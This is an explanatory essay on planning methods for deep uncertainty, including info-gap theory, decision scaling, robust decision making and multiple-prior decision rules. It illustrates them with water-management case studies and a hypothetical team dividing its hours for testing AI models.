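Suppose the team estimates that a model will improve by 20% after its test and that testers will draw out 80% of its ability. Testing early leaves plenty of time to draw out the model's ability, but this plan fails if the model later improves by more than 60%. Testing just before release leaves little room for later improvement, but this plan fails if hurried testers draw out less than 50%. Measured in percentage points, the early plan can tolerate an error of 40 and the late plan an error of 30, so the early plan is more robust.

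But a ten-point error may be routine in one estimate and extraordinary in the other. Suppose the team checks its records and finds that its past estimates of improvement were typically off by 20 points, and its estimates of how much ability testers would draw out were typically off by 10. The early plan can then survive an error twice the usual size, and the late plan one three times the usual size, so the late plan is now more robust.

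Using the typical error as the unit is more sensible than treating all percentage points alike. But it brings back the judgments about plausibility that Hayes and colleagues found to conflict with the theory's premise that nobody knows how large the errors could be. A team with good records of its past errors could use them to estimate how likely each plan is to fail. Without such records, it would have to guess both the estimate and the scale, and it couldn't tell whether a robustness of 3 was reassuring.

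## How does decision scaling use probabilities after the search?

In decision scaling, analysts first map the conditions in which a plan fails, then estimate how likely those conditions are. Info-gap theory, by contrast, needs a best estimate before the analysis can begin. *Decision scaling* (Brown, Ghile and colleagues, 2012) proposed the method for water managers, who had plenty of climate projections but found it hard to base decisions on them.

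### Working back from the decision

The usual study starts with projections from general circulation models, which are computer simulations of the Earth's climate. Analysts correct the projections for known biases and convert them from grid squares hundreds of kilometres wide to the scale of a river basin. They feed the resulting temperatures and rainfall into a model of river flow, feed the flow into a model of the reservoirs, and see how often the city would run short of water.

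A manager who does this with 20 projections may get 20 different answers, ranging from no action to very expensive construction. The projections may also miss a danger altogether, because even a large set gives only a minimum for the range of possible climates. A reservoir can therefore pass every test simply because no model produced the climate in which it fails.

Brown and colleagues reversed the order. The analysts and the people who depend on the system first agree on a threshold, the worst performance they would accept. The analysts then vary the climate systematically, including changes that nobody considers likely, and record how the system performs under each change. They plot the results on a *response map*. Its axes are the conditions they varied, and its regions show where performance is above or below the threshold. Finally, they consult the projections to judge how plausible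 the conditions in the failing region are.

Like decision scaling, RDM searches for failures before considering how likely they are, but in decision scaling, using probabilities is a standard last step. By then, the manager only needs to know whether the future climate is more likely to fall in the region that calls for action or in the one that doesn't.

### Boston's reservoirs

Brown and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simplified model of the Quabbin and Wachusett reservoirs, which supply the Boston area and have 255 billion gallons of usable storage. They assumed a demand of 300 million gallons a day, well above actual demand, so the results are not a forecast for Boston. They set the threshold at 95% reliability, a typical planning target, meaning that the system delivers all the water demanded at least 95% of the time. In a real study, the users would choose the threshold.

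To find out which stressors mattered, the analysts generated 50,000 years of artificial inflows and divided them into 50-year periods. Average inflow explained 98% of the variation in reliability between periods. This makes sense for reservoirs that hold more than two years' supply, because a wet year can make up for a dry one. The analysts could therefore concentrate on temperature and precipitation, which together determine average inflow in their model. They varied both over a range wide enough to include all the projections and calculated the reliability for each combination.

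On the resulting map, reliability hardly changes across a large area. It falls rapidly in one corner, where temperature rises a lot and precipitation rises only a little, because in a warmer climate more water evaporates before it reaches the reservoirs. The 95% line separates this corner from the rest of the map.

The analysts added the projections only after the search, using 39 model runs that all assumed the same path for greenhouse gas emissions. They divided the century into four periods and found that the chance of unacceptable reliability was below 15% in each. They concluded that the evidence did not justify immediate action. However, one run fell far below the threshold, and they advised managers to watch whether later projections made that future look more probable.

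The runs with the most warming stayed above the threshold because they also had more rain, while some runs with moderately high warming and little extra rain came close to the threshold or fell below it. Testing only the hottest projections would have missed this danger. Analysts often test a few extreme projections in the belief that the results will cover everything in between.

A response map can only show failures that depend on the conditions the analysts vary. Brown and colleagues did not vary how strongly dry years tend to follow one another, but kept it at its historical level. A climate with the same average rainfall but longer droughts would make the reservoirs less reliable, and the map would not show it. Brown and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested that managers plan separately for droughts lasting several years. They also had not yet shown that the method worked for large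 systems with many goals. *Linking climate projections to performance* later did so for a big urban water supply in Australia, and included uncertainty about demand as well as climate.

### The break-even probability

Whether a 15% chance of failure is low enough to do nothing depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Brown and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two regions and favoured the decision that suited the more likely one. Under this rule, a city acts only if the chance of failure is above 50%, which is reasonable if taking an unnecessary precaution is as bad as being unprepared. They note that analysts can use a more detailed measure of loss instead.

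Suppose a precaution leaves the planners worse off by *a* if a dangerous condition is absent and better off by *b* if it is present. If the probability of the condition is *p*, the expected gain from taking the precaution is

*pb* − (1 − *p*)*a*.

At the break-even probability, this gain is zero. Setting *pb* equal to (1 − *p*)*a* and collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(*a* + *b*) = *a*, so

*p* = *a*/(*a* + *b*).

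For example, suppose a precaution costs 2 units and prevents 40 units of harm. The planners pay for it either way, so *a* is 2 and *b* is 40 − 2 = 38. The break-even probability is always the cost of the precaution divided by the harm it would prevent, which here is 2/40, or 5%.

The experts now only have to say whether the probability is above or below 5%, so two experts who put it at 6% and 60% can agree to take the precaution. A team choosing AI tests could ask its experts the same kind of question.

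In the Boston example, a precaution would be worthwhile at a 15% chance of failure if *b* were more than about 5.7 times *a*. A city that could avoid a disastrous shortage by spending a modest amount on emergency supplies might therefore act, even though Brown and colleagues recommended no immediate action based on the same map and projections.

The formula needs values for *a* and *b*, which people may also dispute. If *a* is 2 but estimates of *b* run from 8 to 198, the break-even probability is anywhere from 20% to 1%. An expert who puts the chance of the condition at 10% then can't tell whether to act. The calculation also treats a loss of 40 units as twenty times as bad as a loss of 2. Planners who especially want to avoid large losses would act at a lower probability.

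### Regulating Lake Superior

The Boston study was an illustration, but the method has also contributed to a real decision about the upper Great Lakes. Engineers can regulate the lakes' water levels above Niagara Falls at only one place, the outlet of Lake Superior. The amount they release affects shipping, hydroelectric power, shoreline property and fish. In 2007 the International Joint Commission, through which Canada and the United States manage their shared waters, began a review of the release plan.

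According to Stratus Consulting's *Climate Change and Water Utility Planning* (2015), the board running the review considered choosing the plan with the highest expected value but decided against it because the probabilities were too hard to estimate. The board also expected that the most likely future, even if identified, would be only slightly more likely than many others. It instead used decision scaling to look for a plan that would do well in a wide range of climates.

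The analysts varied the average net flow of water into the lakes and how much that flow fluctuated. They mapped how many violations of the performance limits to expect under the existing plan for each combination. The plan was acceptable if the average flow rose by up to 5% or fell by up to 15%, but this range was narrower if the flow also became more variable.

Some board members wanted to base the analysis on climate projections, and others trusted only historical statistics. Using the maps, the analysts compared the conditions in which plans failed with historical records, climate models and evidence of the climate before records began, without rerunning the lake models for each source. The members could then see whether their disagreement affected the choice of plan.

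The International Upper Great Lakes Study's *Lake Superior Regulation* (2012) describes how the board reduced more than 100 plans to four. One did at least as well as the other three under every water supply the board tested, and the board recommended a variation of it called Plan 2012. Planners don't need probabilities to choose a plan that is never worse than its rivals, so the last step of decision scaling probably made little difference to that choice. Probabilities matter more when each plan is better in some futures and worse in others.

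The new plan's expected benefits were modest for shipping, power and shorelines. The plan would also do more to protect lake sturgeon, an endangered fish that spawns in the river below the outlet, if the climate became much drier. The board concluded that some extreme water levels might be unavoidable under any plan and recommended continued monitoring so that governments could adapt.

### How the World Bank rations analysis

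A full stress test is expensive, and many projects don't need one. Ray and Brown's (2015) guide for the World Bank, *Confronting Climate Uncertainty in Water Resources Planning and Project Design*, divides the work into four phases so that each project gets only as much analysis as it seems to need.

| Phase | What the team does | Typical effort | When the project can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Screening | Answers a worksheet about the project and its goals | A form of about two pages | Climate has no measurable effect on it |
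| 2. Initial analysis | Uses a simple model to compare climate with other risks, such as population growth | Two or three weeks with existing models; otherwise a month or two | Other risks matter much more |
| 3. Stress test | Builds a full model and a response map | A couple of months and under $100,000 with existing models; otherwise one to two years and up to $200,000 | It has no serious weakness in any climate that might reasonably occur |
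| 4. Risk management | Improves the design and tests it again, or uses a method such as RDM | Depends on the project | The design is robust enough, or the team abandons it |

The assessment of a training course would normally end after Phase 1, while a dam's would continue to Phase 2. For a group of hydroelectric plants on the Sanaga River in Cameroon, the assessment ended after Phase 2. A 1% change in the river's flow changed the plants' energy output by only 0.3% to 0.5%. The people involved had set the threshold at a 20% loss of energy, so even at 0.5%, the flow would have to fall by about 40% to reach it. For two dams in the same basin, the worst case reduced the expected rate of return from 14.5% to 13%, which was still attractive.

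Another hydroelectric proposal needed the full stress test. It failed in 22 of 121 climate projections (about 18%), where failure meant a regret above $500 per gigawatt-hour in the cost of its electricity. The count does not measure how severe the failures were, so Ray and Brown also recommend a grid that combines the size of the impact with the evidence for it. A severe failure that appears in many projections and has support in the historical record gets the most attention. This proposal would have gone on to Phase 4.

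Limiting the analysis of easy cases is sensible, but a mistake in an early phase can hide a serious problem. Phase 2 is particularly concerning because it uses climate projections to decide whether a project needs a climate stress test, and Ray and Brown themselves argue that projections cover too narrow a range. A project that would fail just outside that range could be dismissed before anyone drew the map that would reveal the failure. The bank could check for this by running full stress tests on a random sample of dismissed projects.

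### Late projections can still be wrong

Consulting projections at the end does not make them more accurate. Stratus Consulting warns that analysts often calculate likelihoods from how many projections agree, which assumes the projections are broadly correct. In the Boston study, Brown and colleagues treated all 39 runs as equally probable. But climate models have similar resolutions and simplify many of the same processes, so they can all be wrong in the same direction. If all 39 runs overestimated future rainfall, correcting them would move every point on the map towards the failing corner, and the chance of failure could be far above 15%.

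Brown and colleagues accept much of this. To turn projections into proper probabilities, they would need to know how often similar projections had been right, and nobody can check a projection for 2080 yet. They describe their figures as subjective weights that help managers decide which risks to examine first, and don't claim they are the true probabilities.

If managers need subjective probabilities anyway, they could arguably use ordinary decision analysis from the start. Hobbs, Chao and Venkatesh (1997) did this for investments on the Great Lakes in *Using decision analysis to include climate change in water resources decision making*. They found that ignoring climate change could waste 10% or more of a project's construction cost, so beliefs about it mattered. But they concluded that climate uncertainty did not deserve special treatment, because they saw no difference in kind between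 it and other risks.

Defenders of decision scaling can answer that the order of work affects which failures people find. An error in the projections can hide a failure completely if analysts start with projections, but if they start with a map, the failure still appears on it and the error can only make it look less likely than it is. Analysts can also add new projections to an existing map without repeating the stress test. They need only the chance of landing in a broad region, so they can tolerate errors that would make a detailed forecast useless.

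These are good reasons to search first, but the last depends on where the failing region is. A moderate error won't change the decision if nearly all the projections are far from the threshold, but a small shared error could reverse it if the threshold runs through the middle of them. In that case, late projections are no more useful than early ones. The map at least shows managers when this is the case, so they can look for a design that still works on both sides of the old threshold, which may be easier than getting a better forecast.

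## Do these methods avoid probabilities or hide them?

In decision scaling, analysts openly use probabilities in the last step. Analysts who use robust decision making or scenario discovery often postpone them or leave them out, and call their futures plausible without saying how likely each one is. Critics object that these analysts have already assigned probabilities by choosing a range for each uncertain factor, spreading their runs evenly over it and counting the failures.

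### The same factor on different scales

Suppose a testing team doesn't know how many hours of work it takes to draw a dangerous capability out of a model. It considers anything from 1 to 1,000 hours plausible, and it is comparing two testing plans:

- The broad plan gives many threats a short test. It fails if the capability takes more than 100 hours to bring out, because a short test will miss it.
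- The deep plan gives a few threats a long test. It fails if the capability takes less than 20 hours, because casual users will find it in areas the team never tested.

The team simulates both plans and counts the failures.

| How the team spreads its runs | Broad plan fails | Deep plan fails |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly in hours, 1 to 1,000 | 90% | 2% |
| Evenly in the logarithm of hours, 1 to 1,000 | 33% | 43% |
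| Evenly in successes per hour, 0.001 to 1 | 1% | 95% |
| Evenly in the logarithm of hours, 1 to 10,000 | 50% | 33% |

The model, the attackers and the plans are the same in every row. Sampling hours evenly puts half the runs above 500 hours. Sampling evenly on the logarithmic scale puts a third of the runs between 1 and 10 hours, a third between 10 and 100, and a third between 100 and 1,000. Successes per hour is 1 divided by the number of hours, but sampling it evenly puts half the runs below 2 hours. In the last row, the team only raised its upper limit, and the deep plan went from worse to better.

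Analysts usually also sample each factor independently. If a plan fails only when two factors are both in the top half of their ranges, it will fail in 25% of the runs. But if the two factors always rise together, the figure should be 50%, and if one always falls as the other rises, it should be zero.

A *scenario library*, a stored list of threats against which a team checks its plans, has the same problem. Suppose a library has 40 cyberattacks and 10 biological threats. One plan covers 36 of the cyberattacks and 2 of the biological threats, or 76% of the library. A second plan covers 24 and 9, or 66%. The cyberattacks come in groups of four near-copies, so someone merges each group into one entry, leaving 10 cyberattacks. If each plan still covers the same share of the cyberattacks, the first plan now covers 55% of the library and the second covers 75%. Whoever decides how finely to divide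 the threats can therefore change which plan covers more of the library.

### Evidence from rivers and reservoirs

The hidden weights have changed the results of real studies. Quinn and colleagues (2020), in *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?*, studied the Colorado River Basin, where hundreds of users hold rights to limited water. They sampled possible river conditions in four ways: around recent history, from climate projections, from reconstructions of the climate before records began, and over a range wide enough to span the other three. The factors that mattered most differed between the samples, and so did the ranking of users by how well they could withstand a change.

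Reis and Shortridge (2020), in *Impact of Uncertainty Parameter Distribution on Robust Decision Making Outcomes*, point out that analysts must choose limits and distributions for their uncertain factors. They ran the same RDM analysis with four distributions and found that the conditions identified as causes of failure changed. They still recommended sampling evenly over wide ranges, which makes sense when searching for failures because a narrow range can leave some out.

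The choice of sample doesn't always change the decision. Ciullo, Domeneghetti and colleagues (2023), in *Belief-Informed Robust Decision Making (BIRDM)*, describe a study of an imaginary lake in which different sampling methods changed the robustness scores but not the ranking of the options. Analysts can't know whether the same is true of their own problem until they try more than one distribution.

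Ciullo and colleagues propose a cheap way to try many. Analysts run the simulation once with an even sample, then give each run a weight:

weight = density of the expert's distribution at that run ÷ density of the distribution the analysts sampled from.

To estimate the chance of failure under the expert's beliefs, they add up the weights of the failed runs and divide by the total number of runs. For example, the testing team could reweight its runs, which were sampled evenly in hours, to estimate the result it would have gotten by sampling on the logarithmic scale. A run at 10 hours would get a weight of about 14.5, and a run at 1,000 hours about 0.145.

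They applied this to flood protection on the River Po in northern Italy, where nobody knew exactly what water level would break each levee. Different beliefs about these levels changed both the robustness of the flood measures and their ranking.

Reweighting is unreliable where the original sample has few runs. If the testing team spreads 1,000 runs evenly across the range of hours, only about 19 will fall below 20 hours, so a few runs would largely determine the deep plan's score. Reweighting also can't show what happens at 5,000 hours if the team never ran that case.

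### The complete class theorems

There is also a mathematical argument that people who choose sensibly must act as if they had probabilities, whatever method they use. It depends on the *complete class theorems*. Abraham Wald, who also developed maximin, began to prove them in the 1940s.

One plan *dominates* another if it does at least as well in every future and better in at least one. A plan is *admissible* if nothing dominates it. A *prior* assigns a probability to each future before the planner has seen any evidence, and a plan is *Bayes* if it has the best average result under some prior. Wald (1947) showed in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* that, under "some weak conditions", for any plan that isn't Bayes, some Bayes plan does at least as well in every future.

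The connection is closest when the number of futures is finite. Duanmu and Roy (2016) explain in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* that every admissible plan is then Bayes, and that every plan that is Bayes under a prior giving each future some chance is admissible.

Even this result assumes that planners can mix plans at random. Suppose Plan X scores 10 in Future 1 and 0 in Future 2, Plan Y scores the reverse, and Plan Z scores 4 in both. Neither X nor Y dominates Z, but Z is not the best choice under any prior, because either X or Y always scores at least 5 on average. The theorem still holds, because tossing a coin between X and Y scores 5 on average in each future, which dominates Z. If nobody will accept deciding by coin toss, a planner might choose Z for its guaranteed 4, and no prior would explain that choice.

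With infinitely many futures, the theorems need further conditions, mainly *compactness* and *continuity*. For a single factor, compactness means that its range is limited and includes its endpoints. Continuity means that a small change in the factor causes only a small change in the result. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021) write in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* that without these conditions, some admissible plans are not Bayes. Under other conditions, every admissible plan is at least a limit of Bayes plans, or is Bayes under an *improper* prior, whose probabilities add up to infinity instead of 1. Duanmu and colleagues removed the conditions by allowing a prior to give some futures an infinitesimal probability, one above zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number.

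Most RDM studies compare plans in a finite number of runs, so these complications rarely exempt them from the argument. The argument also applies to cautious rules. Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, argues that someone who follows Wald's approach always chooses as if maximizing expected utility under some prior, even when using Wald's worst-case rule. Similarly, in the earlier comparison of three plans in four futures, the regret rule selected Plan B, which also had the best average for anyone who put the chance of a mild future between 29% and 45%.

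### A prior that nobody holds

The planners may not have been able to name this prior in advance, and it may not even describe what they believe. Suppose a planner can choose randomly between X and Y and wants the highest worst-case expected payoff. The best mix is to choose each option half the time, which fits a prior of 50% for each future. If X's payoff in Future 1 rises from 10 to 40, the best mix is to choose X only 20% of the time, which fits a prior of 20% for Future 1. The implied probability of Future 1 has fallen, although the planner has learned nothing about how likely it is.

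Nor does it follow that a group would agree on a prior, since people with different priors can make the same choice.

Whether someone appears to have a prior can also depend on when they have to choose. Economists had shown that a trader who knows an asset's price but dislikes unknown odds may refuse to trade over a wide range of prices, which nobody with a single prior would do. Greinecker and Kuzmics (2020), in *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*, found that if the same trader has to state in advance the prices at which to buy or sell, their behaviour always fits some prior. Writing a complete testing plan with signposts is more like placing orders in advance, while deciding each case as it arises is more like trading at a known price.

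The theorems do support one serious criticism, which is that the prior they provide may differ from one decision to the next. When someone withdrew Plan C from the earlier comparison, the regret rule switched from B to A. No single prior can make B better than A before the withdrawal and A better than B afterwards. A team that writes down its probabilities would notice this contradiction, but a team that uses regret without them might not.

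### Counting runs is not forecasting

Defenders of exploratory modelling reply that density, the share of runs in a region that fail, describes the sample and is not a forecast. In their view, it only helps analysts decide where to look. DMDU Society's *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery* (2020) describes the practice as treating futures as equally likely at first and judging their likelihood later with the people affected by the decision.

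This is a good reply when analysts only want to know where a plan fails. In the testing team's table, the broad plan fails in every row above 100 hours, and the deep plan fails in every row below 20. The team can report those limits without saying how likely any number of hours is. But if it prefers the deep plan because that plan failed in only 2% of the runs, it is treating the sample as a probability distribution. Even the search for the limits may depend on the sample, because the usual algorithms set them by comparing shares of failures.

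Reporting the limits also gives experts an easier question, as in decision scaling. If both kinds of failure are equally bad, experts only have to judge whether the capability is more likely to take under 20 hours or over 100, which is still a judgement about probability.

### Using several distributions at once

Lempert describes RDM as often using a "third alternative" to choosing one probability distribution or none, in which people keep several views of how likely the scenarios are. Analysts calculate each plan's average result under every view, then look for a plan that does well under most of them. This keeps the experts' disagreement visible. But if analysts simply count the views that favour each plan, they face the same problem as when they count futures, because near-copies of one view can outnumber the rest.

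Decision theorists call such sets of distributions *imprecise probabilities* or *multiple priors*. In *Plausible Priors*, Siniscalchi describes them as a distinguishing feature of several theories that depart from ordinary expected utility.

Part of the motivation comes from an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests they think black has less than a one-in-three chance. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think black has more than a one-in-three chance. No single probability fits both choices. Both make sense for someone who prefers known odds, since only red and "black or yellow" have known odds among the four bets.

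In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler turned this attitude into a formal rule, *maxmin expected utility*. The planner calculates each plan's expected utility under every prior in a set, records the lowest figure, and chooses the plan whose lowest figure is highest:

choose the plan *q* with the largest value of min E*ₚ*[*u*(*q*)], where the minimum is over all priors *p* in the set.

The method is the same as ordinary expected utility if the set contains one prior, and the same as the worst-case rule if the set contains every possible prior. The table applies the method to the earlier Plans A, B and C, treating their payoffs as utilities and using three ranges for the chance of a mild future.

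| Experts' range | A's lowest average | B's lowest average | C's lowest average | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 90% | 6.75 | 6.5 | 5 | A |
| 35% to 60% | 4.88 | 5.45 | 5 | B |
| 20% to 60% | 3 | 4.4 | 5 | C |

The rule could therefore give a testing team a middle position between expected-harm and worst-case ranking. But one pessimist can decide the result. In the last two rows, adding one expert who says 20% changes the choice from B to C, and adding optimists, however many, cannot change it back. The team has to decide whose estimates to include in the set, and that choice can matter as much as choosing a probability.

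Bewley's *Knightian decision theory* instead assumes inertia, meaning that planners keep their current plan unless an alternative is better under every prior in the set. With a range of 35% to 60%, a team that currently uses C should move to B, which is better throughout that range. A team that uses A should keep it, because B is worse at 60%. Two teams with the same evidence could therefore end up with different plans only because they started with different ones.

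### The Bayesian answer

A Bayesian can represent the same disagreement with a *hierarchical prior*, which assigns a probability to each expert's distribution. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a mild future at 35% and another at 60%. If the team thinks each is equally likely to be right, the combined chance is 47.5%, so the team should choose A.

This has a clear advantage when evidence arrives. If a mild future occurs and the team later faces a similar choice, it can use Bayes' rule to raise its confidence in the second expert from 50% to about 63%. Evren (2024), in *Second-Order Representations*, shows how someone can hold such a belief about the possible distributions and update it this way while still being averse to unknown odds. So aversion to unknown odds isn't a reason to give up Bayesian updating.

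Cooke (2014), in *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change*, complains that people often invoke deep uncertainty to prevent quantification. He also argues that Knight's "uncertainty" meant subjective probability, and that Knight envisioned a scientific way of measuring it. That reading is debatable, since Knight described uncertainty as unmeasurable. But the complaint is fair, because an analyst who refuses to state probabilities and then counts futures is still relying on numbers, and has made them harder to criticize.

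However, a hierarchical prior moves the disagreement to the weights. In the example, the team should choose A only if it gives the second expert a weight of at least 42%. For threats with no past cases, the team has no record of either expert's accuracy to base that weight on. Bayesians are right that an individual can still pick a number, but a group may disagree about the weights for the same reasons it disagreed about the threat.

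### Where the search has to stop

Every method that searches for failures requires someone to decide which futures are plausible enough to include. That decision is a judgement about probability, even if nobody states a number. Robalino and Lempert made such a judgement when they rejected futures in which a new energy technology spread far faster than any had before. They had good evidence for that limit, but they were still judging what was likely.

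Judgements about which scenarios are plausible can change. Climate researchers have long used a scenario called RCP8.5 to represent very high greenhouse gas emissions. E&E News' *Worst climate scenario probably won't happen, scientists say* reports a commentary arguing that its emissions are "probably no longer plausible", and that most experts expect about 3°C of warming, well below what the scenario implies. Planners make a probability judgement whether they remove the scenario for this reason or keep it.

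Including everything that is physically possible doesn't solve the problem, because analysts can include only what they think of. Ciullo and colleagues mention a levee on the Secchia, a tributary of the Po, that failed during a minor flood in January 2014. Animals had burrowed into it, a cause that engineers don't commonly model. A very wide range also makes the number of failures depend mostly on where the range ends.

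Analysts can at least check whether the choice of upper limit changes which plan fails less often. On the logarithmic scale, the testing team's broad plan fails less often than the deep plan if the upper limit is below 2,000 hours, and more often if it is above. The team then needs to decide only whether a capability might plausibly take more than 2,000 hours to bring out, and can ignore disputes over whether the limit should be 500 or 1,500. Its choice of plan still depends on the logarithmic scale, so it should repeat the comparison on other scales.

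Deep-uncertainty methods therefore can't be described as free of probabilities, but they do let people search for failures, and often choose a plan, without agreeing on a single probability for each future. The complete class theorems don't contradict this, since a prior that would justify a choice afterwards need not be one that anyone held or accepted beforehand. A team that relies on this argument should publish its ranges, its scales and its reasons for leaving threats out, so that someone with different beliefs can check whether the choice still holds.

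## Is there evidence that these methods improve decisions?

There is good evidence that organisations use these methods, and some evidence that people who use them make different choices. No study appears to have shown that those choices turn out better. Evidence of use or of changed choices doesn't establish that decisions improved, because an agency can ignore an analysis it commissioned and a manager can switch to a worse plan.

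### Rivers, cities and missiles

RAND lists water planning, energy and coastal resilience among the areas where it uses RDM. One of the best-known cases is the Colorado River, which several American states share under a compact. Analysts working with the states and the US Bureau of Reclamation, a federal water agency, looked for the best combination of projects in each of many possible futures, then counted how often each project appeared. Projects that appeared in most of the combinations became the first steps of the plan, and the rest would wait until it was clearer which future was unfolding.

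This is a sensible way to find projects worth starting now, but it can miss some. Suppose a basin needs one new reservoir in every future, and the best site is in the north in half the futures and in the south in the other half. Neither reservoir appears in most of the combinations, so the plan starts without either. Analysts can avoid this by grouping projects that do the same job before counting how often they appear.

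RDM's developers report that the work helped the rival parties on the Colorado River agree on where the system was vulnerable and how to adapt. They also describe a study for Raleigh, Durham, Chapel Hill and Cary, four neighbouring cities in North Carolina. The cities had been using fixed operating rules and investment plans. The study developed adaptable investment plans and triggers based on the current risk of a water shortage, and it helped the cities coordinate despite their different goals. That coordination is useful in itself, but these are the developers' own accounts, and agreement on a plan doesn't show that the plan is good.

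The closest case to dividing testing hours among threats comes from defence. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) examines which air-launched weapons the American military should stock when nobody knows which wars it will fight. A stock suited to one enemy may be nearly useless against another, much as hours spent on biology tests reveal little about cyberattacks.

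One study put a fast model that assigns weapons to targets inside a program that generates 20-year series of military campaigns. It tested different mixes of weapons against many thousands of these series, which varied in both the threats and the funding available. One strategy worked across a wide range of futures. It depended on the rules for restocking after each campaign as well as on the mix of weapons, because weapons used up in one campaign are unavailable for the next until they are replaced.

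A testing team could learn from this to plan how it will reassign its hours after each new model, not just how to divide them at first. However, the team has no figure for how much harm another ten hours of testing would prevent, whereas the armed forces can measure on a test range how well a missile destroys a certain kind of target.

Lempert and colleagues presented their work as a proof of concept and discussed how RDM might fit into the Defense Department's planning. Their work therefore doesn't show that the department bought different weapons, let alone that it was better prepared for war.

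Other defence research has the same limit. Loeb (2005) applied exploratory modelling to purchases of precision-guided weapons, and criticised planners for predicting demand from a few specific scenarios and not properly accounting for cost. Leftwich, Knopman and colleagues (2019), in *Air Force Capability Development Planning*, recommended deep-uncertainty methods, particularly RDM, to the US Air Force. Turan, Kahagalage and Elsawah (2026), in *Multi-Objective Robust Decision-Making Approach to a Joint Problem Under Deep Uncertainty*, applied a version of RDM to planning military fleets and the workforce to run them. Researchers have found the methods worth using for more than twenty years, but a military that adopted them might have made the same purchases without them.

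### Do people choose differently?

Unlike case studies, experiments can isolate the effect of a method on people's choices. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked participants to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, given several goals and a lot of uncertainty. All participants explored a large set of options with a decision-support tool, which presented scenarios to some of them and forecasts to the others.

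The two groups explored the options in similar ways, but people who saw scenarios were significantly more likely to choose a strategy that performed well across the full range of uncertainties. Gong and colleagues attribute most of the difference to this group's greater attention to the worst futures.

This is the best evidence that presenting uncertainty as scenarios changes decisions. Whether it improves them depends on what a robust strategy gives up. In the earlier comparison of three plans, switching from Plan A to the more cautious Plan B loses 3 units on average in the mild futures and gains 2.5 in the harsh ones. The switch is an improvement only if the chance of a mild future is below about 45%. An experiment that counts robust choices as successes can't show whether the participants gave up too much.

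If scenarios work mainly by drawing attention to the worst futures, they could push a team choosing AI tests towards worst-case ranking, which is one of the two rules it was trying to avoid. The team could guard against this by looking at what each plan gives up in the good futures as well as how it fails in the bad ones.

Studies of working managers are less common. RAND researchers led by David Groves surveyed water managers at workshops with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency in southern California. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) evaluated scenario discovery using behavioural experiments and interviews with decision-makers. Such research can show whether managers understand the results and find them useful, but a manager's opinion after a workshop is weak evidence about a plan that has to work for decades.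 People also often like an analysis that leaves their decision unchanged.

The older practice of writing scenarios by hand also has little evidence behind it. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2015), in the *Strategic Management Journal*, describe evidence of its effect on managers' thinking as "almost nonexistent". An extensive search found only three experiments on managerial judgement, all using students. Two tested whether scenarios affect people's confidence and reached opposite conclusions. The third found that scenarios made people less sensitive to how a question was worded and improved participants' ratings of the quality of their own decisions.

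Phadnis and colleagues also mention a field study in which companies that used scenario planning grew faster. This result at least comes from outside the laboratory, but growing companies can more easily afford planners, so the growth may have led to the planning.

### Would another method have recommended the same plan?

If several methods recommend the same plan, planners might worry less about which method to use. Hall, Lempert and colleagues (2012), in *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty*, applied both RDM and info-gap theory to greenhouse gas emissions. In their problem, the climate might change abruptly after crossing a threshold whose position was uncertain, and policymakers might learn about it over time. The two methods led to "similar but not identical" recommendations, even though they order the analysis differently and differ in how they treat gains, losses and imprecise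 probabilities.

Sniedovich, a fierce critic of info-gap, reviewed a draft of the paper. By his account, it compared four strategies over 2,662 combinations of uncertain values. He argued that with so few combinations, the researchers could have checked each strategy in every one and had no reason to use info-gap's local measure. He also complained that the draft did not specify how the researchers calculated the strategies' results, so nobody could reproduce them.

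His first point is right if the goal is to find the most robust strategy. But the researchers wanted to compare the two methods, so they had to apply info-gap as its users do.

He also objected to the draft's statement that neither method strictly ranks the options and that both instead summarise trade-offs for people to judge. He quoted Ben-Haim to show that info-gap does rank plans once someone sets the required result. The draft's description still fits how many analysts use the methods, but if people have to judge the trade-offs, the comparison is weaker evidence. The same researchers interpreted both analyses, which may partly explain why the recommendations were similar. Both analyses also used the same climate-economy model, so an error in that model could have skewed both results in the same way.

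Evgenii Matrosov and colleagues have also applied both RDM and info-gap to the same water-planning problem. In related work, they compared RDM with a search for the least expensive plan, and these two methods led to different plans. They advised water planners to use both, to find a plan that is inexpensive and also performs well on several measures across a wide range of futures. This is reasonable advice for a water company, though it doubles some of the work, and someone must still decide how much extra cost the robustness is worth.

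Some of the differences between methods come from how analysts set them up. *Comparison of info-gap and robust optimisation methods for integrated water resource management* examines two such choices: whether to measure robustness near a best estimate or across the whole range, and whether to compare existing plans or have an algorithm generate them. The second choice matters because analysts who correctly identify the most robust of five existing plans may still recommend a poor one if none of the five is good.

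### The same results, scored differently

Even within a single method, the measure of robustness can change the winner. The earlier comparison of three plans in four futures already had three winners, one for each of three rules. Other well-known rules give still more answers:

| Rule | Plan chosen |
|---|---|
| Highest average over the four futures | A |
| Best worst result | C |
| Smallest largest regret | B |
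| Best plan in the most futures | A and C tie |
| Best plan over the widest range of probabilities for a mild future | A |
| Highest average of the plan's best and worst results | A |

Plan B is the best choice only when the plans are judged by regret. Its regret stays low because it comes second in all four futures. It therefore suits someone who wants to avoid a large mistake, but not someone who picks the plan that comes first in the most futures.

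The last rule is a special case of one named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz. The planner picks a number α between 0 and 1 to express confidence, and scores each plan as

α × best result + (1 − α) × worst result.

The table uses an α of 0.5. Plan C ranks first if α is below 0.3, B if it is between 0.3 and a third, and A if it is higher. A planner who changed α from 0.28 to 0.35 would therefore switch from the most cautious plan to the least cautious, though few people could explain why their confidence was 0.35 and not 0.28.

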